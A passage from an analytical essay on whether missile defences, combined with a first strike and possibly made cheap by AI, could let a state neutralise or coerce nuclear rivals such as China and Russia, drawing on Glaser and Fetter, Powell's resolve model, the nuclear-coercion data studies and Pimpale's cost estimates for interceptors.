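Glaser and Fetter worked through the Chinese case. In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. About 20 stood in silos, and a US attack would probably have destroyed nearly all of them. The other 25 or so were on trucks, and Glaser and Fetter thought they would probably survive if China moved them out of their bases early in a crisis and operated them well. The rest is arithmetic:

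1. If 80 percent of the 25 missiles launch successfully, 20 warheads fly towards the United States.
2. The defender fires two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 30 percent chance of a hit, a warhead gets through 49 percent of the time.
3. About ten warheads arrive.

That is just at the lower end of their range for meaningful damage limitation. If China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, most of the 20 would get through.

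The assumed timing of the strike matters more than the kill probability. Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russia. Glaser and Fetter considered this implausible because the United States would have no reason to strike in peacetime. They argued that a first strike would come in a severe crisis or a conventional war, by which time the rival would have dispersed its forces. The RAND Corporation, which they cite, estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive a US attack in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 if they were on high alert. Its estimates for 2003 were 6 and 15 respectively.

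Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases. He concluded that Chinese leaders set a very low standard for deterrence. They accepted a force that might be able to retaliate, apparently because they believed no enemy would bet its cities on the chance that it couldn't. If Wu is right, a state trying to coerce China would have to remove even a small possibility of retaliation.

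In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu called it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economy and technology. China's buildup since then supports his view. Glaser and Fetter used a forecast of slightly more than 100 Chinese ICBMs able to reach the United States by 2030. The 320 new silos alone far exceed that number, although China has not yet made warheads for all of them.

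Li and Wu argue, however, that building more weapons is a poor way for China to protect its arsenal. The United States has so many warheads that the arsenal's ability to survive a first strike would barely change if either side halved its forces or increased them by half. It depends instead on how much of the Chinese force the United States can find. This seems right for the share of a hidden force that survives, but a larger arsenal would still leave more surviving weapons. The 320 new silos also add to the number of warheads a first strike would need. Aiming one at each would use up nearly a quarter of those now on US ballistic missiles.

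American sensors affect how many Chinese warheads get through the defence, as well as how many survive a first strike. A decoy only has to look like a warhead from the radar's direction, and radars in Alaska and California observe the front. Li and Wu note that the THAAD radar in South Korea would observe Chinese warheads bound for the United States from behind, where a cheap decoy might look different from a warhead. China could improve the back of its decoys, at extra cost. China therefore has a reason to object to the radar, even though THAAD interceptors cannot stop an ICBM.

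### A single surviving submarine

A submarine either escapes with all its missiles or is lost with all of them, whereas half a silo field can survive. The shares in the table don't show this difference.

Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea, each with 64 warheads and an independent 10 percent chance of escaping a first strike. On average, about 26 of the 256 warheads survive, but a defence that could handle 26 might be inadequate because the warheads survive in groups of 64. There is a 66 percent chance that none survives and a 34 percent chance that at least 64 do. For the chance of any submarine escaping to be below 10 percent, each submarine's chance must be below about 2.6 percent.

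If a Russian submarine carries about 100 warheads, as War on the Rocks estimates, today's 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of them even if the submarine used no decoys, and about 76 would get through. That is more than would get through from a full Chinese launch if the defence stopped 90 percent of the warheads.

Interceptors in orbit would face all 16 of the submarine's missiles rising from one place. The constellation formula gives the number needed for one shot at each missile, assuming global cover, an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second and a release time of 30 seconds. It is about 6,400 interceptors in orbit if the missiles burn for 190 seconds and about 33,000 if they burn for 100 seconds. The Congressional Budget Office's $743 billion orbital layer has 7,800 interceptors, enough for one surviving submarine with the slower-burning missiles if the interceptors' orbits passed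 over the submarine's location. A second submarine nearby would double the requirement.

Submarines are also the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers must rely mainly on sound, but the sea distorts sound and is noisy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

The Cold War record is less reassuring than this suggests. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green found in a 2015 article that the US Navy had tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, especially between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Long and Green also found that the United States had some success locating Soviet mobile missiles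 by intercepting signals. Lieber and Press write that at times the Americans trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

Winter-Levy argues that the advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. The two accounts are compatible, because trailing every submarine at sea would still have left the Soviet Union with hundreds of land-based missiles. But the Soviet leadership was slow to adapt, even though its second strike was at stake. Anyone who argues that rivals will always fix their weaknesses in time has to explain this case.

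China's submarines have been easier targets than Russia's. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged the Type 094, the main Chinese type, noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Its first missile had a range of about 7,000 kilometres, so the submarine had to leave the seas near China to threaten the continental United States, passing islands from which the United States and its allies can listen. China has since improved the submarine and built a longer-range missile, the JL-3, which the Pentagon thinks has probably entered service. With enough range, Chinese submarines could stay in home waters, protected by their own navy. For now, China's hidden missile trucks probably contribute more to its second strike than its submarines.

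### What an attacker cannot find out beforehand

Even an attacker with good weapons and good intelligence would have to launch a disarming strike without knowing whether its plan would work. The interceptors have been tested 20 times, but nobody can rehearse the whole strike. Winter-Levy made the same point about attempts to disable the networks that carry launch orders. An attacker can test its methods only on a model of those networks, because testing them on the real ones might look like the start of a war. The model's accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about a closely guarded system.

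Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear strike appears to have destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

The first strike and the missile defence are also likely to fail together. If more enemy missiles survive the strike, the defence has fewer interceptors for each one, so a larger share gets through. The strike and the defence may rely on the same satellites and the same assumptions about the enemy. A rival that has dispersed its missiles in a crisis will probably also have prepared its decoys.

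Suppose the target of a first strike has 600 warheads. There is an 80 percent chance that the strike and the missile defence both work as planned, in which case 5 percent of the warheads survive the strike and 10 percent of those get through the defence. Otherwise, 20 percent survive and half of those get through. On average, about 14 warheads get through. If the strike and the defence succeeded or failed independently, with the same probabilities, the average would be about 9. The bad case matters more than the average, because a leader would be accepting a one-in-five chance that 60 warheads get through.

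The rival may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attack lands. Glaser and Fetter estimate that China would have 30 minutes or less to detect an attack, decide and launch, and closer to 15 if the attacking missiles came from submarines. If China managed this at Hami alone, the defence would face missiles from all 110 silos there. With one warhead per missile and leakage of 10 percent, 11 warheads would get through. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American capabilities might push China either to build more weapons or to adopt launch on warning. If a rival were certain to launch in time, a first strike on its silos would be almost pointless. An attacker might doubt that the rival would launch in time, but could not rule it out.

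*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues for the combined approach despite these problems. It considers a first strike or a defence alone unlikely to succeed, even for a state with a large lead in AI, but finds it plausible that a strike could destroy enough of a rival's force for a defence to deal with the rest. The formula supports this reasoning. The essay still concludes that the United States could probably not do this to China, which could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces in the meantime.

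### Why a leader might still want it

The strongest reason for damage limitation applies once war seems likely. In ordinary times, a leader compares attacking with peace, and the prospect of losing even one city is enough to rule out an attack. In a severe crisis, according to Glaser and Fetter, the leader may have to choose between waiting, which risks a first strike, and attacking, which makes a retaliatory strike certain.

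Clifford's figures show how much this can change the decision. Suppose that if a leader waits, there is a probability q that the enemy launches everything and kills 120 million people, and that if he strikes first, retaliation kills 10 to 40 million. A leader who counted only expected deaths in his own country would strike if q exceeded a threshold of between 8 and 33 percent (10/120 to 40/120). This calculation ignores deaths on the other side and treats the estimates as reliable, which they would not be. But it explains why a government could value a capability it would never use in peacetime, and why strategists since the 1960s have feared that defences would encourage both sides to strike first in a crisis.

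Lieber and Press argue that being able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons might also discourage the rival from starting a conventional war, or from using nuclear weapons if it were losing one. They add that the United States would gain little by not pursuing this ability, because it will keep improving its sensors and precise conventional weapons for other reasons, and rivals will react to those improvements anyway.

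Glaser and Fetter consider these benefits real but small. In their view, the United States already has a strong deterrent against attacks on its territory, and its conventional forces and those of its allies should be enough to deter a major Chinese attack in East Asia. They weigh the benefits against a more intense arms race, worse relations with China and greater danger in a crisis. They also think China could defeat every American programme they examined if it operated its forces well. Their 2016 judgement about conventional forces is the most open to challenge, because it depends on a military balance that was already shifting in China's favour.

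Damage limitation has a further drawback for a state seeking coercive power. If its shield can stop only what survives a first strike, the state is safe only after it has carried out a large nuclear attack. Its rival has to believe that it would start a nuclear war over the matter in dispute, with only an untested estimate of the retaliation it would suffer. Past crises give little reason to believe this. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals several times, but that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in such an attack.

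## Whether a defended state could extract concessions

A state that trusted its missile defences could refuse demands backed by nuclear threats. Forcing a rival to make concessions would be harder, because compelling is usually harder than deterring. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word "compellence", explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a rival can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act. It can obey a compellent threat only by acting publicly before a deadline, without knowing whether one concession will lead to further demands.

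### A contest in running risks

When both states are vulnerable, both kinds of threat are hard to believe, because carrying them out would destroy the state that made them. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". No leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over a border dispute, but troop movements and alerts raise the danger that a false alarm or a nervous commander will start one. The first side to find this shared danger intolerable backs down.

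Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, applied it to the American ground-based system a few months after President George W. Bush ordered its deployment. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear war it would accept in order to prevail:

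1. Let w be what the state gains by prevailing, s what it loses by giving way, and d what it loses in a nuclear war.
2. If the state presses on and runs a risk r of war, it can expect w × (1 − r) − d × r.
3. Giving way yields −s. Pressing on is at least as good if r is no larger than R = (w + s) / (w + d).

This is a fuller version of the earlier inequality G > p × L, with w + s as the gain.

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the two sides bid in risk. The side willing to go higher wins, but both run the risk up to the point where the loser quits. If both governments know who is more resolute, no crisis occurs, because the less resolute one would run a risk only to lose. Crises break out when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, both usually quit well below their resolve, the most risk they would accept. In Powell's main example, each state sees an even chance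 that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state whose resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

### What a shield does to resolve

A defence that cuts the expected loss d by a share e makes the state behave as if its resolve were (w + s) / (w + (1 − e) × d).

Suppose two states dispute an island. On a scale where nuclear war is worth −100, winning the island is worth 5 and losing it is worth −5. Without a defence, each state's resolve is 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The table shows how one state's resolve grows as its defence improves.

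| Cut in expected loss | Expected loss in a nuclear war | Largest risk the state would run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 18% |
| 80% | 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 67% |
| 95% | 5 | 100% |

The undefended rival's resolve is still 9.5 percent. If it knows these numbers, it should give up the island even to a state with a mediocre defence.

If the defended state instead demands that the rival's government give up power, the defended state's stakes stay the same, but the rival's leaders expect to lose their positions and perhaps their lives, a loss of 90. Their resolve is 95/105, or about 90 percent. The defended state becomes more resolute than the rival only when its defence cuts its expected loss by about 94 percent. Powell similarly concludes that, in real disputes, a small nuclear state could still deter the United States from overthrowing its government unless the American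 defence were virtually flawless.

At 95 percent, the defended state loses no more from war than from backing down, so it can credibly threaten to start a war deliberately, without leaving anything to chance. A rival that believed the threat would submit if it stood to lose 90 by submitting and 100 in a war. A decisive strategic advantage would work this way, but in the example it appears only when the defence is nearly perfect.

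The example may still overstate the benefit of defence, because it leaves out losses that defending the homeland would not prevent, such as deaths in allied countries and the collapse of trade. If those losses came to 10, even a perfect defence would give the state a resolve of only 10/15, or 67 percent, well below the 90 percent of a government fighting for survival. Leaders who consider surrender as bad as war would accept any risk of war, so a defended state could not show greater resolve than they do.

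A shield can also make a nuclear strike on its owner more likely. If a rival's resolve is 40 percent, an undefended state with a resolve of 9.5 percent would leave the rival alone, and there would be almost no danger. A defence that cut the state's expected loss by 80 percent would raise its resolve to 40 percent, and each side might expect the other to yield. If the resulting crisis carried a 10 percent chance of war and the defence had a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of a strike on the defended country would be 2 percent. In Powell's calculations, this chance rises as the defence improves, then falls once the defence is very good.

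In Powell's model, the danger rises because leaders with a defence have less to lose and so press harder, even when they know exactly how well it works. He finds that a defence leaves the United States better off on average but makes a nuclear weapon more likely to hit it. Moderately good defences change little, however. When the rival is probably determined, they make the United States only slightly more willing to intervene and the rival only slightly more willing to back down.

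Powell calls his numbers suggestive. His model treats all nuclear attacks as alike and assumes that neither side can slow the growth of the danger except by quitting. The model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### How much damage is too much

The value of e depends on how a leader counts losses. In 1965 McNamara defined assured destruction as the loss of a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered this to a fifth of the population and half of industry. Bundy thought such figures had little to do with how political leaders decide. He called one bomb on one city a catastrophic blunder and ten bombs on ten cities a disaster beyond history.

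Powell takes Bundy's view for disputes between the United States and small nuclear states. He cites Fetter's estimate that a 20-kiloton weapon, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, would kill 40,000 people in a sparsely populated city without civil defence and injure another 40,000. Few American interests in a regional dispute would justify that many casualties.

A defence that stops 99 percent of warheads meets one of the two standards and fails the other. The table shows how such a defence would perform against attacks of different sizes, assuming that each warhead gets through or fails independently of the others. The last column concerns the dispute over the island and assumes that the leader considers losing one city as bad as losing them all.

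| Warheads launched | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Largest risk the state would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 69% |
| 60 (North Korea's stockpile) | 0.6 | 55% | 20% |
| 620 (China's stockpile) | 6 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,600 (Russia's warheads on missiles) | 16 | about 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |

A 99 percent defence would leave Russia, China and North Korea all without a deterrent by McNamara's standard of 200 one-megaton warheads, but by Bundy's it would only make a president bolder towards North Korea and change almost nothing with China or Russia. Actual leaders probably fall between the two. Any president would rather lose 16 cities than several hundred, but a defence that reduced the losses that much would give him leverage only if he would risk 16 cities, and not several hundred, for something he wants.

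To have a 95 percent chance of stopping every warhead, a defence could let each one through with a probability of at most about 1 in 1,200 for North Korea, 1 in 12,000 for China and 1 in 31,000 for Russia. These limits differ so much that a shield could change relations with one rival but not with the others.

- Small arsenals. A 99 percent defence would let a US president discount most North Korean threats against American cities. North Korea could still threaten Seoul with artillery and Japan with shorter-range missiles, so Washington would remain cautious about any demand that endangered the government in Pyongyang.
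- Medium-sized arsenals. A 99 percent defence might stop everything if a Chinese attack consisted of only ten or twenty missiles, but not if China launched most of its force. Over Taiwan, the likeliest cause of a crisis, the government in Beijing regards its own stake as vital, so its resolve would be high.
- Large arsenals. Against Russia, the defended state would need a very successful first strike as well.

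### Two studies with opposite answers

The evidence on whether nuclear advantages win concessions comes mainly from two data sets. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Because several states sometimes made a demand together, the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

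Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent. Adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors left no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. The data therefore suggest that nuclear weapons did not help challengers, but not that they made success less likely. Nuclear states also made shows of force about as often as others, 78 percent of the time compared with 74.

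The 16 percent figure bears most directly on missile defence, because a perfect shield would leave a nuclear rival in roughly the position of a non-nuclear state, unable to retaliate against the challenger's cities. Targets without nuclear weapons often refused anyway. Iraq stayed in Kuwait in 1990, Manuel Noriega held on to power in Panama in 1989, and the Taliban would not hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. The United States had to go to war to drive out the Iraqis, capture Noriega and overthrow the Taliban. A shielded state might likewise have to win a war to get what it wanted, and its opponent could use nuclear weapons against the shielded state's troops and allies.

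Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states, 52 pairings, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals. His explanation is close to Powell's model. A state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a war, so it will run a greater risk. If this is right, a shield should help even more than extra warheads, because it directly reduces the damage the state would suffer.

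Each side has criticized the other's data. Kroenig used a standard list of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of them involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. This appears in Kroenig's data as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Wars won after a threat had failed, such as the Gulf War, also appear as victories.

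In an online exchange, Kroenig (2013) replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's results made no sense. He noted that many of their statistical models implied that states with weaker nuclear or conventional forces were better at coercion, and he took this as a sign that something was wrong with the data. His warning is fair, but a finding that strength made no difference would be less strange than he suggests, because weak states may make threats only when they expect to win.

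Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found his result fragile. His 52 observations were 26 confrontations, each counted once from either side. A coding error had also made the estimate look more precise than it was. After they corrected this and used a method suited to small samples, the probability of a result at least as strong as Kroenig's arising by chance was about 7 percent, instead of the 0.3 percent he had reported. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they removed Britain and France, which had mostly acted as allies of the United States.

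Higgins and her colleagues found that winning crises correlated more consistently with having a secure second strike than with having more weapons. This offers some support for the view that a shield would be coercive, because the shield would take away the rival's secure second strike. But they caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

Both studies have a selection problem, since states choose which disputes to enter. Nuclear states might, for example, make threats only over the hardest issues. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked this and found that nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51 percent compared with 72 percent). In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley argued that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so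 the weapons and the behaviour may have a common cause. He also questioned how researchers decide which state is the challenger, using the Cuban missile crisis as his example.

Success rates also don't account for the size of the demand. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons demands a village and succeeds one time in three. After it builds a bomb, it demands a province and again succeeds one time in three. Its success rate hasn't changed, but its bargaining power has grown. The data on threats cannot rule this out, so they are better evidence that nuclear powers' threats often fail than that nuclear weapons add no bargaining power.

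### The few explicit nuclear threats

Most of these threats had nothing nuclear about them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They found ten since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded:

- The United States forced Japan to surrender in 1945, after using two atomic bombs.
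- The United States got Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, although the Soviet Union also gained something.
- In 1969 the Soviet Union sounded out other governments about a nuclear strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China returned to talks on their disputed border.

Downes and Glaser distinguish crises in which states expect nuclear threats from those in which the threats come as a surprise. A government that expects such threats and stays in the dispute anyway is probably very determined, so the balance of forces does little to predict who will win. If the threat is a surprise, the target has to reconsider its whole position at once, and a lopsided balance should matter more.

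A shield might be most coercive if its effectiveness came as a surprise. Rivals who watched a defence being built over ten years would avoid disputes they expected to lose, or enter them prepared. But a rival already deep in a crisis might have to give way if a state suddenly showed that it could reliably tell warheads from decoys. The demonstration would have to convince the rival within days, however, and Japan's surrender in 1945 is an imperfect guide, because Japan had seen atomic bombs used on two of its cities.

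Rivals might also concede before any threat is made, leaving no threat in the records. Downes and Glaser think such cases are rare, since a concession large enough to matter would be easy to see and they know of none. They add that a target has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still concede if it does. Both points seem sound for the past, but a shield far better than any in the historical record could give rivals less reason to wait, if they feared that conceding late would leave them worse off.

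Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that different types of nuclear crisis follow different logics, which would explain why statistical studies disagree. Case studies can capture more of these differences. Richard Betts, in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), examined the main Cold War crises in which Washington or Moscow hinted at using nuclear weapons. He concluded that American presidents were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared for what would follow if their threats failed. He also rejected the idea that the United States had been safe in the 1950s, because its leaders already feared that some Soviet bombers would get through.

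Betts found that leaders mostly hated the risk of nuclear war and ran it only when they hated backing down more. He doubted that Schelling's theory described them, because he read it as advice to maximise risk. Powell replied that the theory predicts this behaviour. If leaders do behave this way, a shield would mainly affect those looking for a reason to stand firm, rather than those looking for something to seize.

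### The American monopoly

The nearest historical equivalent to a perfect shield is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded nothing. In 1946 Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear facilities everywhere and the United States would have given up its bombs last.

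The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. Downes and Glaser classify the move as deterrence, and Stalin ended the blockade only after an airlift had kept the city supplied for months. Meanwhile, he imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe and built his own bomb. The lists in *Standoffs*, which exclude demands made during wars, contain no American compellent threat between 1945 and 1961.

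The limits of the US arsenal were part of the reason. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 the Harmon committee, a group of US officers, studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten US allies with invasion even though it could not hit American cities.

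Some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's government disowned the speech. NSC-68, its main strategy paper of that year, had already rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and it would probably not make the Kremlin give in. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By January 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

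American superiority was much greater by then, but the results were similar. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had promised to work for the liberation of Eastern Europe, yet Washington made no nuclear threat when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Eisenhower and Dulles later credited nuclear warnings with ending the Korean War in 1953. Downes and Glaser found the evidence unconvincing for every channel through which Washington supposedly sent these warnings.

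The Cuban missile crisis is the best case for the view that nuclear superiority wins concessions. The United States had many times as many strategic weapons as the Soviet Union, and the Soviets withdrew their missiles. But President Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, a paper for the Stimson Center think tank, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that Kennedy himself came to reject nuclear superiority at the most dangerous point of the crisis.

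A state with a future missile shield could threaten far worse destruction than Truman could during the American nuclear monopoly, because it could have thousands of accurate warheads and much better intelligence. But its rivals would be far stronger than Stalin was in 1946, because they would have nuclear weapons within range of its allies. Truman led a country that had just demobilised, so his restraint is weak evidence of how another government would behave. A leader without his scruples might have demanded more, though the Harmon committee's figures suggest he would not have got much of it without a war.

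### Defence against other people's threats

Advocates of missile defence usually want to resist coercion, a more modest aim than compelling other states. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, warned in 2001 that small states could "hold our people hostage to nuclear blackmail" to keep American forces from stopping aggression. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) extends this argument to Russia and China. Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in President Trump's first term, now works at the National Institute for Public Policy, the same think tank as Costlow. He argues that a stronger defence would complicate any attacker's planning and make limited nuclear strikes, or threats of them, less useful. The Heritage Foundation has long made a similar case, adding that a defence gives leaders more time to decide.

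The argument has support beyond conservative think tanks. In 2023 the bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress set up, recommended defences able to "deter and defeat coercive attacks by Russia and China", but not a shield against their whole arsenals.

As Canavan and Costlow argued, a modest defence can take away a rival's ability to threaten small attacks. Suppose Russia threatened to fire three warheads at the United States unless it stopped supplying an ally. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of destroying its target, it would have an 88 percent chance of stopping all three, assuming no decoys. Powell's model leaves out this advantage because it includes only one kind of nuclear attack. His finding that moderate defences make little difference applies to rivals that would fire everything they have.

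Promises to defend allies also have to be believable. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. A defence that protected New York against a small attack would make the American promise easier to believe. But a rival that could no longer easily threaten New York might threaten Paris instead, and allies might worry that a protected United States would take more risks on their territory.

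The threats that a limited defence blocks are mostly meant to deter its owner from helping an ally or defending an existing border. The defence would therefore help its owner keep what it and its allies already have. To take something from Russia or China, it would have to face their full arsenals, which a limited defence cannot stop, over stakes that their governments would probably value more than the owner would.

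## What AI short of superintelligence could change

Missile defences stay small mainly because they are expensive, and much of an interceptor's price covers the labour of engineers, managers and inspectors. If AI systems did most of that work, a state could afford a far larger defence, perhaps years before anyone built a superintelligence.

The fullest version of this argument comes from Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, and sets his scenario in the mid-2030s. Either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. Its systems write most software and do nearly all routine office work, but they are not necessarily superintelligent. The leader attacks its rival's nuclear forces without warning in peacetime, when most missile trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are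 in port. It then has to stop whatever survives, which he expects to be a few dozen missiles. His defence has three parts:

- Ground-based interceptors that each carry tens of small kill vehicles. AI cuts the price of one interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million.
- About 100,000 interceptors in orbit, for roughly $20 billion in total.
- Lasers that help to tell warheads from decoys.

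He thinks the leader could build all this in three to five years. He does not expect it to stop an intact arsenal.

### What a $3 million interceptor would take

AI can cut a price by no more than the share that comes from the work it replaces. If that share is a and AI does the work s times more cheaply, the price falls to 1 − a + a/s of its original level, which is always above 1 − a. The table shows how much of the present cost would have to be eliminated for Pimpale's prices to hold.

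| Item | Price now or estimated | Pimpale's price | Share of cost that has to vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptor | $70 million | $3 million | 96% |
| Brilliant Pebbles weapon and housing, without launch | $1.3 million | $100,000 | 92% |
| Congressional Budget Office's orbital interceptor, with launch | $22 million | $200,000 | 99% |

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 or 22 percent. Making and launching the rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

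Pimpale replies that every supplier could make the same saving. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for development and testing, spread over very few units. He also thinks that a company like SpaceX could make today's ground-based interceptor for about a quarter of the price without AI, and AI would then have to cut the price by a further factor of six. His argument makes a tenfold fall in cost believable for a weapon produced by the thousand. A fall of 20 or 100 times would need almost every supplier to become that much cheaper, and no company has shown anything like it. Rocket Lab spent about $5.7 million on each launch of its small Electron rocket in 2024, nearly twice what Pimpale expects a finished interceptor to cost, although the $5.7 million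 includes research on future rockets.

If Pimpale's price were right, the defender could afford to shoot at the decoys too. Suppose a new enemy missile releases 10 warheads and 90 convincing decoys, the worst case in the earlier cost table. If each interceptor carries 20 kill vehicles and the defender sends four at every object, it needs 20 interceptors, which would cost $60 million against a missile that might cost $500 million. Each interceptor's silo would add about $21 million, by his figures, and AI would do little to make concrete and digging cheaper. With separate silos, the total would be $480 million, so the defender would spend about as much as the attacker in a case where it now spends 24 times as much. Pimpale suggests housing interceptors in batteries to reduce the cost of silos.

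More interceptors alone would not solve problems that make every shot fail at once, such as blinded radars. Very light kill vehicles might do worse than current ones against a warhead inside a large balloon.

### A hundred thousand satellites for $20 billion

Pimpale assumes that each orbital interceptor weighs 1,000 kilograms, that launch costs $100 per kilogram and that the hardware costs $100,000, for a total of $200,000 per satellite. The Congressional Budget Office's average, as quoted by The War Zone, is $22 million per satellite, about 110 times as much. Dividing the Office's $743 billion total by its 7,800 interceptors gives about $95 million each, but that figure isn't comparable because the total also pays for 20 years of replacements.

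The weight he assumes is reasonable. Studies compared by the Arms Control Association assumed between 600 and 3,000 kilograms, and Lair and colleagues calculated 715 kilograms for an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second and 1,835 kilograms for 6 kilometres per second. His launch price is much harder to accept. Lair and colleagues put the list price of a Falcon 9 launch at about $4,200 per kilogram and report that SpaceX's own cost may be as low as $857. The table shows what launching 100,000 satellites would cost at these prices, at the $500 the Congressional Budget Office assumed, and at Pimpale's $100.

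| Satellite | Total mass | $4,200 per kg | $857 per kg | $500 per kg | $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 715 kg (4 km/s) | 71,500 tonnes | $300 billion | $61 billion | $36 billion | $7 billion |
| 1,000 kg (Pimpale) | 100,000 tonnes | $420 billion | $86 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,835 kg (6 km/s) | 183,500 tonnes | $771 billion | $157 billion | $92 billion | $18 billion |
| 5,420 kg (8 km/s) | 542,000 tonnes | $2.3 trillion | $464 billion | $271 billion | $54 billion |

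The cost of launch alone fits his budget only at $100 per kilogram and only for the slower interceptors. That price depends on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket. In June 2026 the Aerospace Corporation (2026), a research centre that advises the US government on space, still described lower costs per kilogram as a goal of SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin. SpaceX raised the price of a Falcon 9 launch early that year, and Lair and colleagues expect Starship to be busy launching Starlink satellites and orbital data centres. AI might improve rocket designs, but the price of a launch depends mostly on how often the same rocket can fly.

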